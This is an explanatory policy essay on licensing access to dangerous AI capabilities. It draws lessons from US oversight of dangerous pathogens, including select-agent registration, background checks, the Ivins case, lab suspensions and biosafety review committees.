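# Licensed access to dangerous AI capabilities: who is let in, who supervises them, and who could keep training during a pause

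## What is licensed access, and why limit a dangerous capability to a few?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This excluded most defenders as well as attackers.

Under licensed access, an authority bans a capability for general use but permits a few users to have it on conditions, because it seems too dangerous to allow everyone and too useful to give up. Governments have regulated work with dangerous pathogens and human embryos this way for decades. In AI, a dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen, that could cause large-scale harm if misused or left uncontrolled. Anthropic's programme was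 not a licensing scheme, though it resembled one in many ways, and the difference matters for most of what follows.

### Licences, certificates and registers

A licence is permission to do something otherwise forbidden. It is given to a named holder, the licensee, comes with conditions, and can be withdrawn. The licensing body is the authority that grants, supervises, suspends and revokes licences. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), and adds that it also imposes duties on the licensee. One of his examples is an English act of 1552 that required a licence to keep an alehouse. Parliament wanted to control "abuses and disorders" there, so the publican had to answer for his customers' behaviour as well as his own. An AI company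 licensed to offer a dangerous model would be in roughly the same position, answering for what its customers do with the model as well as for its own conduct.

The economist Milton Friedman, who distrusted licensing, distinguished it from two milder controls in *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962). Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without an authority's approval. Registration requires people to put their names on an official list, but the authority cannot refuse anyone. Under certification, an authority vouches for a person's skill, but people without the certificate may still do the work. In most American states at the time, anyone could practise as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants.

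A control is a licence if people may not do the work without it, whatever its official name. American states call some nursing staff "certified nurse aides", but the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) treats the certificate as a licence because nobody may do certain work in a federally regulated nursing home without it. The same test works for AI. A government that makes developers report their largest models keeps a register. If it can also forbid them to go ahead, it is licensing them.

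Trusted access, the company programme that gives vetted users a model the public cannot use, resembles a licence in that it excludes most people, requires users to accept conditions, and lets the company withdraw the model. But the company controls only its own product, so an outsider who gets the same capability from a rival supplier, or trains a model that has it, breaks no rule of the programme. Under the National Governors Association's definition, a licensee answers to a body that the state appoints, whereas a trusted user answers to a supplier that may also want the user's business.

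Lighter tools than a licence exist, so licensing needs a justification. Friedman thought the respectable argument for licensing doctors was harm to third parties, though he still concluded against it. If an incompetent doctor hurts only his patient, that is between the two of them, but if he starts an epidemic, he harms people who never agreed to the treatment. That example is close to the actual worry about pathogen research and about AI models that could assist it. Nebraska's rules, which the National Governors Association quotes, require more than harm. Practitioners must also work so independently that nobody can supervise them closely, the scope of the practice must be clear enough to define, and the acts must not be mostly things the public does anyway. The supervision condition weakens the case for licensing AI users whose every request passes through a company's servers, because they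 are much easier to watch than doctors, but the same is not true of a company training a new model inside its own data centre.

### Using a model and training one

So a licence could cover either using an existing dangerous model or training a new one.

If a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) on its own machines, users send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface, or API. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that an API lets developers of software that predicts or designs biological molecules monitor use and keep guardrails in place. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the guardrails and share copies that the developer cannot recall. Carter and Butchello would therefore release in full only tools with very little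 potential for misuse, and would set easier conditions for API access than for downloads of the same tool. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structure. Anyone may query a version of it, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights.

Revoking a user's permission to use a hosted model ends their access from that day on, and the model stays with its host. It does not undo what the user has already done with the model, such as writing an exploit.

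A licence to train is harder to take back, because revoking it after the run ends still leaves the developer with finished weights, which anyone holding the file can copy, and staff who know how to produce another model. The danger also begins before the model has any users. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of a competing country promptly stealing a new model from a poorly secured computing cluster, which no rule about deployment would have prevented. He also describes a halfway arrangement, in which a developer needs a licence only to deploy but must then show that it trained the model safely. This gives the developer a reason to train safely, but it doesn't help once a model has been stolen.

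Training is also harder to license than use, because a licensor can test an existing model before allowing its use but cannot test one that hasn't been trained yet. Smith notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after training. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction between licensing the creation of the most advanced systems and licensing their spread. It puts the tracking and licensing of hardware ahead of both, and says a full American regime would probably need substantial new legislation.

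### Select, supervise, correct

Any licensing scheme of this kind, whether for viruses or AI models, has three jobs. The first is to select licensees. This requires deciding whether to license a person, an organisation or a single project, what applicants must prove, who judges the proof, and how many licences to issue. Checking an applicant's identity and employer may be enough for a low-risk tool, but it gives little evidence of whether the person is reliable and none of whether a particular experiment is wise.

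It then has to supervise them. How well it can do so depends on whether it can see the licensee's own reports, the premises, the records of use or the model itself, and on how it would learn of something the licensee would rather hide. Access through an API makes supervision much easier, and Carter and Butchello count this as a main reason to manage access at all, besides keeping bad users out.

Last, it has to correct them when something goes wrong. Somebody must have the power to suspend a licence quickly, on known grounds, and the licensee must have a way to contest the decision and regain the licence. Somebody must also decide what happens to the virus in the freezer or the weights on the disk. The difference between use and training affects this job most, because securing every copy of a trained model may be harder than closing an account.

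### The unilateralist's curse

The main argument for keeping the list short applies even if everyone on it means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want the common good and can each take some step alone. The step is in fact harmful, but each actor estimates its value with some error. Most see that it is a bad idea, but one overestimates it badly enough to go ahead, and the others' restraint does not prevent the harm. As in an auction, where the winning bidder tends to have overvalued the goods, the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average, and the highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen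 or two for hunting, mistakenly believing that a few could do little harm.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and that their mistakes are independent. One actor refrains with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5%, the chance that at least one of five actors misjudges the step is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. It passes one half at fourteen actors and reaches 92% at fifty, though each actor's chance of error stays the same. Bostrom and colleagues consider a harsher case, in which the step is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the actors' errors. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of misjudging it, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

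A licensing scheme can lower both numbers in the formula. If careful selection brought *p* down from 5% to 1%, the chance with fifty licensees would still be 39%, and with five it would be about 5%. Vetting therefore helps a good deal, but it is not a substitute for limiting the number of licensees. The argument is also stronger when a step is irreversible, so it applies more to training than to the use of a hosted model.

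Strict control can also block good projects. If a good project needs the consent of five separate reviewers, and each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, the same formula gives a 23% chance that the project is stopped. Bostrom and colleagues treat a single reviewer's power to block a project as the same problem in reverse.

One reply is that sensible actors would see the problem and allow for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues roughly that an actor's decision to go ahead matters only if nobody else would, in which case the others must all think it a bad idea, so the actor should hold back. The reasoning is sound, and Bostrom and colleagues had already worked out how much caution it requires. In their example, a lone actor should proceed on any estimate above zero, but the estimate must exceed 0.54 standard deviations when there are two actors and 1 standard deviation when there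 are four. The actor therefore has to know or guess how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could manage the calculation in practice.

Experiments support this doubt. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers were among those who responded to written scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. People usually went ahead when the step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even where others might have known more. A dislike of being solely to blame for a bad outcome made them more cautious, and it reduced excessive action when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. If these findings carry over to real laboratories and companies, a short list of named licensees would reduce the number of people who could err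 and make each of them feel responsible.

Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies for the unilateralist's curse that include deferring to an existing institution and holding a majority vote, and a licensing body could provide either. They also note that where no international rule exists, deferring to national law recreates the problem among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the project is the one that allows it.

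### What restriction costs

A short list leaves fewer people to check the work. The same mathematics that makes the highest of many estimates untrustworthy makes their average fairly good, as long as people are right more often than not and their errors are independent. Secrecy loses this benefit. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that this is hard to fix. Outsiders cannot judge whether a dangerous finding should be released unless they know what it is, and whether to tell them is the question in dispute.

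Voting also makes dissent harder. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress seems to have come from such mavericks, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the vote might include people affected by the decision, which is an argument for giving a licensing body some members who hold no licence.

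Limiting access also leaves some defenders without the capability. By June 2026 the roughly 50 initial partners in Anthropic's programme had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That gives some idea of what other software maintainers were missing. The company was then adding about 150 organisations. Because limits can exclude defenders, Carter and Butchello treat fair access as equal in importance to security, and want criteria that legitimate researchers can meet even in unusual circumstances.

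Licensing also gives power to licensees. Friedman thought it almost inevitable that the members of a trade would capture its licensing and use it to keep newcomers out. Upjohn Institute's *Occupational Regulation & Licensing* sums up research by the economist Morris Kleiner, which found that licensing does little for the overall quality of services but raises licensees' pay and opportunities. Wheeler saw a similar pattern in broadcasting, where economic power from the licences turned into political power. Most of this evidence comes from trades in which a bad practitioner harms one customer at a time, so it shows the drawbacks of licensing more clearly than its possible value against a catastrophe.

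Wheeler also objects that people can simply operate without a licence. His agency once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected freely downloadable models to make pirate AI about as easy to set up. This is a serious problem for licensing the use of models whose weights are already public, but less so for licensing frontier training, which takes thousands of specialised chips.

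### When actors share the same errors

The figures of 23% and 92% hold only if the actors make mistakes independently, and real actors seldom do. They read the same papers, run the same tests and feel the same commercial pressure. If every actor were wrong on exactly the same occasions, the chance that at least one is wrong would stay at 5% however many there were.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose half of each actor's 5% comes from a common fault that misleads everyone at once, and the other half is the actor's own. The table compares letting any single actor go ahead with making five actors decide by majority vote.

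| Who can set the harmful step going | Independent errors | Half of the error shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| Any one of 50 | 92% | 73% | 5% |
| A majority of 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5% |

Shared error weakens the case for a short list, but even when half the error is shared, fifty actors are still far more dangerous than five. The effect is larger in the bottom row, where a committee of five almost never approves the harmful step if its members judge independently, but approves it about twenty times as often if they share a blind spot. Bostrom and colleagues, who propose voting as a remedy, say it reduces bias only to the extent that the voters' biases are independent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinion from a single guru, so their agreement carries about as much information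 as one person's view.

Selection can make this worse without anyone intending it. If a licensing body admits only applicants who have the same training and measure danger with the same tests, its licensees will tend to miss the same things, and so will reviewers drawn from the same circle. The body would do better to seek some reviewers who use different methods and have no stake in the outcome, even if that makes meetings slower and less comfortable.

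## How are researchers who handle dangerous pathogens selected, supervised and corrected?

In the United States, anyone who wants to work with anthrax, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other dangerous agents needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program. The health department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program together.

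The US rules on dangerous pathogens began after a man unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that covered only transfers between laboratories. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. By 2002, Congress had extended the rules to possession and use and restricted who could have access.

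### How an institution and its staff get access

The health and agriculture departments keep a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins they consider a potentially severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list has included anthrax, Ebola, smallpox, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and a bacterium that wilts plants. The departments must review it every two years, and a revision took effect in January 2025.

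An institution that wants to hold a listed agent has to register with the programme, stating which agents it wants, which rooms it will use, what work it plans and who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. Officials can refuse to register an institution, so what they call registration is really a licence.

The certificate also covers only specific rooms, agents and lines of work, and a laboratory that wants to add to them must apply to amend it. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 960 approved amendments, more than half of them changes to existing work objectives. New institutions can wait years for approval. One of the seven whose applications succeeded in 2024 had applied in 2019.

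Each institution must also name a responsible official, who answers for its compliance with the rules. It must write security and biosafety plans, train its staff and keep records of what it does with the agents. An employee of the licensee therefore does much of the daily supervision.

People need approval as well as institutions. Under the U.S. Code, the institution decides who has a legitimate need to handle the agents and sends their names to the government. The FBI then carries out a security risk assessment, which sounds broader than it is. It is an electronic search of records to see whether the person falls into one of the categories that Congress has barred. The 18 people whom the FBI identified as restricted in 2024 came under five of them:

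| Reason for refusal | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful user of a controlled substance | 3 |
| Adjudicated "a mental defective", in the statute's old language | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |

The law also bars fugitives, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and most nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts three years. In 2024 the programme approved 4,210 people and refused 18. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. The programme refused between 10 and 30 people in each year from 2015 to 2023. The low refusal rate shows that the check seldom changes which applicants get in, but it doesn't prove that the check is useless, since people who know that they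 are barred may never apply.

Before giving anyone access to the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, institutions must also carry out a suitability assessment, which checks the person's conduct, health and reliability, and they must keep monitoring the person afterwards. In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to single out these agents, and they created a group called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and plague. In 2024, 119 institutions, just over half of those registered, were allowed to work with at least one Tier 1 agent. Their staff must report any problem, their own or a colleague's, that could make access unsafe. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* cites Justice Department advice on workplace violence, which gives some idea of the behaviour assessors should look for. The employer, not the FBI, judges suitability,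 so the quality of the judgement depends on how willing the employer is to look for problems.

None of these steps involves judging whether a given experiment is worth its risk. The programme must separately approve a few kinds of experiment, and review committees judge others project by project.

### What inspectors see

The annual report for 2024, which came out in September 2025, was still the newest in July 2026. Its main figures are these:

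| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Institutions registered at year's end | 230 |
| People with approval at year's end | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program visit with or without notice and check rooms, plans and records. Since 2020, the programme has scored institutions on their size, agents and past compliance to decide which to inspect first. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% within its target of 30 business days. It tells institutions about serious safety or security findings immediately.

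Between visits, the programme relies on institutions to report any theft, loss or release immediately. "Release" covers a bite from an infected animal or a needlestick as well as an escape from the building, which makes the total of 273 releases less alarming. Of these, 190 came from laboratories outside the programme, such as hospital laboratories that handled a patient's sample before anyone knew what was in it. Reporting institutions gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people, 876 of them at these unregistered laboratories, and nobody fell ill. Most of the nine losses were bookkeeping errors, for example when someone had used up a vial without updating the inventory.

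These numbers depend on honest reporting, so a year with few reports could mean that laboratories were careful or that they did not report every incident. Inspectors also cannot check a vial against an inventory unless they know the vial exists. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health found decades-old smallpox in the storeroom of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus. The next year the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, although supervised, had been mistakenly shipping live anthrax for twelve years to nearly 200 other laboratories. GAO describes both incidents and says that neither caused a human infection.

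When inspectors find a problem, the institution normally has 30 days to fix it. If the failings are systemic, it can instead agree to a corrective action plan with target dates, which the programme monitors. If health or safety is in danger, the programme can suspend all or part of a registration until the institution has dealt with the danger, and it can revoke the registration for repeated or very serious failures. It can also refer a case to investigators who may seek a fine, and it tells the FBI about possible crimes. In 2024 one institution entered a new corrective plan, the programme referred one to the agriculture department's investigators over its inventory and records, and the FBI received 14 notifications, nine of them about the losses.

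### Bruce Ivins

The hardest case for the selection process is that of Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher who had passed it. He began working in 1980 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he alone had prepared and mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. He died in July 2008 of an apparently intentional overdose, after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him, so no court ever tried the case.

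In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington authorised a panel of nine, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's psychiatric records and draw lessons from them. The panel released its findings in March 2011. As the Associated Press reported in *Panel*, it concluded that his psychiatric history when he was hired would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if the screeners had known about it.

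Background investigators could have learned of Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off his annual medical forms, but he did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he joined the institute. The investigators had permission to interview her and read her records, because he had signed several waivers of his medical privacy, but they did neither. In his last months at work, many colleagues noticed that he was deteriorating, and some saw a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it.

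*Mar. 25* (Lake, 2012), a blog discussion of the case, quotes some of the panel's findings at length. The institute did not routinely test civilian scientists for drugs or alcohol. The psychiatrist who treated Ivins from 2000 to 2008 recommended committing him to hospital because he was suicidal and homicidal, yet thought he should have full access to agents such as anthrax. The panel therefore wanted someone not involved in a worker's treatment to judge the worker's fitness, and wanted workers to release their complete medical records as a condition of access.

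The FBI's records check, introduced after the attacks, would not have filled the gap. Ivins evidently passed it, since he kept his access to the strain of anthrax in the letters until November 2007. The Army also gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. The Army withdrew his access to that strain only after the FBI had raided his house. It withdrew his access to all laboratories in March 2008, when he failed to report a laboratory accident promptly.

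The case's value as evidence depends partly on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to review the science behind its investigation. The Council's committee concluded that the available scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011) reproduces the passage. The committee did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as handwriting or behaviour, and it did not clear Ivins.

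The behavioural panel thought his psychiatric history offered "considerable additional circumstantial evidence" against him, according to NPR's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). That claim deserves some caution because the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI during the investigation. The panel also read the records after the FBI had named him, and almost any troubled history looks like a warning to people who believe they know what came next.

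The findings about vetting are more reliable, because they do not depend on whether Ivins mailed the letters. The Army let Ivins, who had a serious psychiatric history, handle anthrax for decades without reading files he had given it permission to read. If he was innocent, though, better vetting of him would not have prevented the attacks.

### Two suspensions

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from animals, after cleaning a chamber used for aerosol experiments. The university did not report the infection until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, had pressed it for records. The CDC stopped the university's work on the bacterium that month and suspended all its work with select agents at the end of June. Inspectors then found other failures, including access to agents by people without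 approval. The university had to show the CDC that it had corrected the failures before work could resume. The suspension ran into 2008, and in February of that year the university agreed to pay $1 million.

In July 2019 the CDC suspended the registration of the Army institute at Fort Detrick where Ivins had worked. A flood in May 2018 had disabled the steam plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater, and staff had switched to a chemical system. The CDC judged the new system inadequate and found that staff were not consistently following some safety procedures. The institute had to improve its wastewater treatment and procedures before the CDC let it restart part of its work in November 2019. It returned to full operation at the end of March 2020.

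Both suspensions stopped the dangerous work but left each institution a way to resume it. They differed in how the CDC learned of the problem. Inspectors could examine the wastewater system at Fort Detrick, but they have little to examine when a lab doesn't report an infection. At Texas A&M, only an outside group with no official role brought an unreported infection to light. A reporting system gives labs a reason to hide accidents if the penalty for admitting one outweighs the risk of being caught hiding it.

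Canada has tried to keep heavy penalties from discouraging accident reports. Breaking its pathogen rules can bring up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors generally cannot use what a person reports about an accidental release, or an infection it caused, in a criminal case against that person. This protection does not cover false or misleading reports. Canadian officials and laboratory staff told GAO that people still had reason to report accidents despite the penalties.

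Fines work only on some licensees. The American programme chooses not to fine federal laboratories, in part because the government would be paying itself. Suspension is therefore the main threat against an Army laboratory, but it harms the government too, because it stops useful research on vaccines and treatments along with the unsafe work.

### When the regulator owns laboratories

The CDC and APHIS supervise other organisations' laboratories, but they also own some of the laboratories that need the programme's approval. GAO's first test of good oversight is whether the overseer is structurally separate from those it oversees. In 2017, GAO found that the programme failed this test.

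The agencies had already tried to limit the conflict. In 2003 the CDC moved its half of the programme into an office that had no registered laboratories. The main safeguard was an agreement about who would lead inspections. In 2012 it made APHIS the lead inspector of CDC laboratories, and in March 2015 the agencies amended it so that the CDC would lead inspections of the agriculture department's laboratories. Later that year APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of laboratories that its own department owned or helped to run. APHIS officials said that they had overlooked the amendment. GAO did not report that these inspections had been lenient.

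There is a case for keeping the programme where it is. Its officials told GAO that inspectors could consult CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and that the CDC's location helped it respond quickly when the live anthrax shipments were discovered in 2015. A separate regulator would have to hire or borrow such expertise. Great Britain does have a separate regulator for laboratories that work with pathogens, the independent Health and Safety Executive, but it too cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies.

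The two departments accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations and said they would explore ways to make the programme more independent. By December 2017 the programme had a joint procedure under which each agency leads inspections of the other's laboratories, with checks before and after each visit. In April 2018 APHIS put in writing that the head of its half of the programme reports to the agency's top office. An outside review made eight more recommendations in March 2019. By September 2020 the programme had realigned the reporting lines at APHIS, documented how it makes decisions and planned for an independent board to assess the remaining risks. GAO has since marked all 11 of its own recommendations as implemented.

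These changes reduced the conflict without removing it. The CDC and APHIS still ran the programme jointly in 2024, and the programme cannot pass GAO's test of structural separation as long as they also own registered laboratories. The Defense Department had a similar problem with its internal safety programme for select agents. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* recommended measures to ensure that programme's independence, and the department agreed.

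### What background checks can detect

A records check is good at finding what an authority has already written down, such as a conviction, an indictment or a person's immigration status. Its rules are clear enough to apply to thousands of people in the same way, and applicants can appeal if they think the record is wrong. It cannot find an illness known only to a person's doctor, or a grievance that a person has kept private. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist who served on the Ivins panel, described malicious insiders as "grievance collectors", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The check also misses someone who becomes dangerous a year after passing, unless the change leaves a record.

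Reviewing medical files is a more thorough check, and it would have revealed a lot about Ivins. But many people have psychiatric histories, and very few of them carry out a bioterrorist attack. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile existed.

If very few scientists intend harm, even a very good psychological test would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people with approval intends harm, and that a test catches such a person nine times out of ten and wrongly flags only one harmless person in a hundred. It would flag about 89 harmless people and, probably, the dangerous one. Someone would have to investigate some 90 scientists and decide what to do about those whose files were ambiguous. Scientists who expect this may also avoid seeing a psychiatrist, which would leave the employer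 with fewer records to review and the scientist in worse health.

It is not clear how well personnel reliability programmes work. These programmes, which combine background checks with continuing medical and behavioural checks on people in sensitive posts, spread after 2001. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported that nobody had evaluated their cost, effectiveness or impact. The government's biosecurity advisers warned in NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that imposing a national programme could have unintended consequences for research. Evaluation is difficult partly because insider attacks are so rare that a programme could run for decades without anyone learning whether it had stopped one.

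Background checks also do little to prevent accidents, such as a scientist pricking a finger or a chemical system failing to sterilise wastewater. Training, equipment and inspections have to deal with those.

Colleagues work beside a researcher every day, so they can see some of what the files leave out. They are also the people most likely to be friends with the researcher, to need the researcher's help with an experiment, or to fear that a report would harm both their careers. The health and agriculture departments both run confidential systems that anyone can use to report concerns about select agents. Since 2015 these systems have received at most five reports a year, and in 2024 they received one.

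## How do review committees decide which hazardous projects go ahead?

A reliable researcher can still propose an experiment that is too dangerous, so governments and institutions usually have a review committee judge whether a project may go ahead and on what conditions.

These committees vary widely. In the United States, a university or company sets up an institutional biosafety committee to review its own scientists' work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the federal government on research that someone could misuse. The World Health Organization (WHO) Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research oversees work on the smallpox virus. In Britain, the Licence Committee of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) decides project by project who may do research on human embryos. Embryo research can't start an epidemic, but the committee is a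 useful comparison because British law forbids the research without a licence and the committee's written procedure is unusually detailed.

| Committee | Who sits on it | What it asks | Force of its decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | At least five people, two of them from outside the institution | Can this laboratory do the experiment safely? | Binding on higher-risk experiments | Left to the institution |
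| NSABB | Outside experts, 18 of whom voted in 2012 | Do the benefits of sharing the research outweigh the risk of misuse? | Advice to the government | None, but officials may reject the advice |
| WHO variola committee | Members from every WHO region, with scientific advisers | Does work with live smallpox virus serve public health? | Mostly advice to WHO | Governments can reopen the matter at the World Health Assembly |
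| HFEA Licence Committee | Up to seven people, appointed by the Authority's chair | Does the research need embryos, and is its purpose one that the law allows? | Binding | A fresh hearing, then a separate appeals committee |

### Local biosafety committees

American biosafety committees follow guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on genetic material altered or made in a laboratory. The guidelines apply to institutions that receive NIH money for such research. Each committee must include at least two members who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The committee considers the organism, the planned change to it, the containment and the staff's training. The riskier experiments cannot begin until the committee approves them.

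A local committee knows the building and the people, which a committee in Washington would not. But most of its members may be the applicant's colleagues, and their employer wants the grant. The committee also has a narrow question to answer, which is whether the experiment can be done without an accident. A laboratory can meet that standard and still publish a method that someone else could use to cause harm.

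### The H5N1 papers

This happened in 2011 with two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that can cause severe disease in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for people. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) found no fault with safety at either laboratory, as both teams had worked under rigorous conditions with oversight from the select agent programme.

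The board thought the main result was valuable because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. It also thought the details would let others make such a virus. It wanted health officials to learn of the danger without the method being published, so in December 2011 it recommended withholding key details of both studies, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

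At a WHO meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and then revised both papers. The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

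The two sides disagreed partly about whether the mutations produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to do so. The minority thought Fouchier's modified viruses did spread that way and seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, so his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it.

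They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help countries watch for dangerous mutations and choose vaccine strains, and feared that withholding the findings would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so the findings could lead surveillance teams to look for the wrong mutations. Those teams were in any case poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

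So the board had new evidence when it changed its mind. Kawaoka believed the members had come to understand the work's importance for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. But much of the new evidence came from the two scientists who wanted to publish, and they knew far more about their viruses than anyone else in the room.

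The board, which could only advise, sent its recommendations to the NIH director and the health secretary (NSABB, 2012). The secretary accepted them on 20 April.

The NSABB saw the papers very late, when the viruses already existed and the researchers knew how to make them again. It said that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. It also wanted a secure way to give sensitive details to people with a legitimate need for them. Without one, redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well.

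The day before the board announced its reversal, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to routinely review research on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

### The P3CO reviews

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviews some experiments before it funds them, under its 2017 *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (the P3CO framework). The review covers projects that officials can reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent in people. Viruses that circulate in nature do not count as enhanced.

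Scientists at the NIH or another agency first judge a proposal on its merits. If it seems to fall under the framework, the agency refers it to an HHS review group, along with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks. The group considers, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the research is ethically justifiable. It then recommends that the agency fund the project, change it or refuse it. The recommendation does not bind the agency, as The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* noted.

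HHS lists only four projects that have gone through this review:

| Referred | Project | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable, with changes |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable, with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable |
| 2024 | Mainly enhanced-pathogen work, details unpublished | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed |

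The two projects from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013, before a government funding pause stopped the relevant experiments. Only the other two of the four were new proposals, and the P3CO group rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in both. The group reviews only the projects that funding agencies choose to send it, so the list may be short because very few scientists propose such work, or because agencies do not recognise it in the proposals they receive.

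Outsiders have had little means of finding out how HHS decides which hazardous projects go ahead. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the federal auditors at GAO, found it unclear how the department reviewed and approved proposals. It recommended a standard for what officials should "reasonably anticipate", since two officials could otherwise read the same proposal differently. It also asked HHS to tell the public about the reviewers' expertise, the group's make-up and how it applied its criteria. HHS had done none of this by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which again called for more openness about how the department assesses and reduces risks. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

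HHS could say how many virologists, safety specialists and ethicists sat on the review group without describing any virus, and GAO did not ask for instructions for an experiment. A detailed account of a rejected experiment might help someone who wanted to do it anyway. HHS also withholds information about the 2024 proposal, on the ground that nobody funded it.

In May 2025 the White House ordered a new policy on this kind of dangerous research, and in June the NIH suspended funding for it until the policy was in place.

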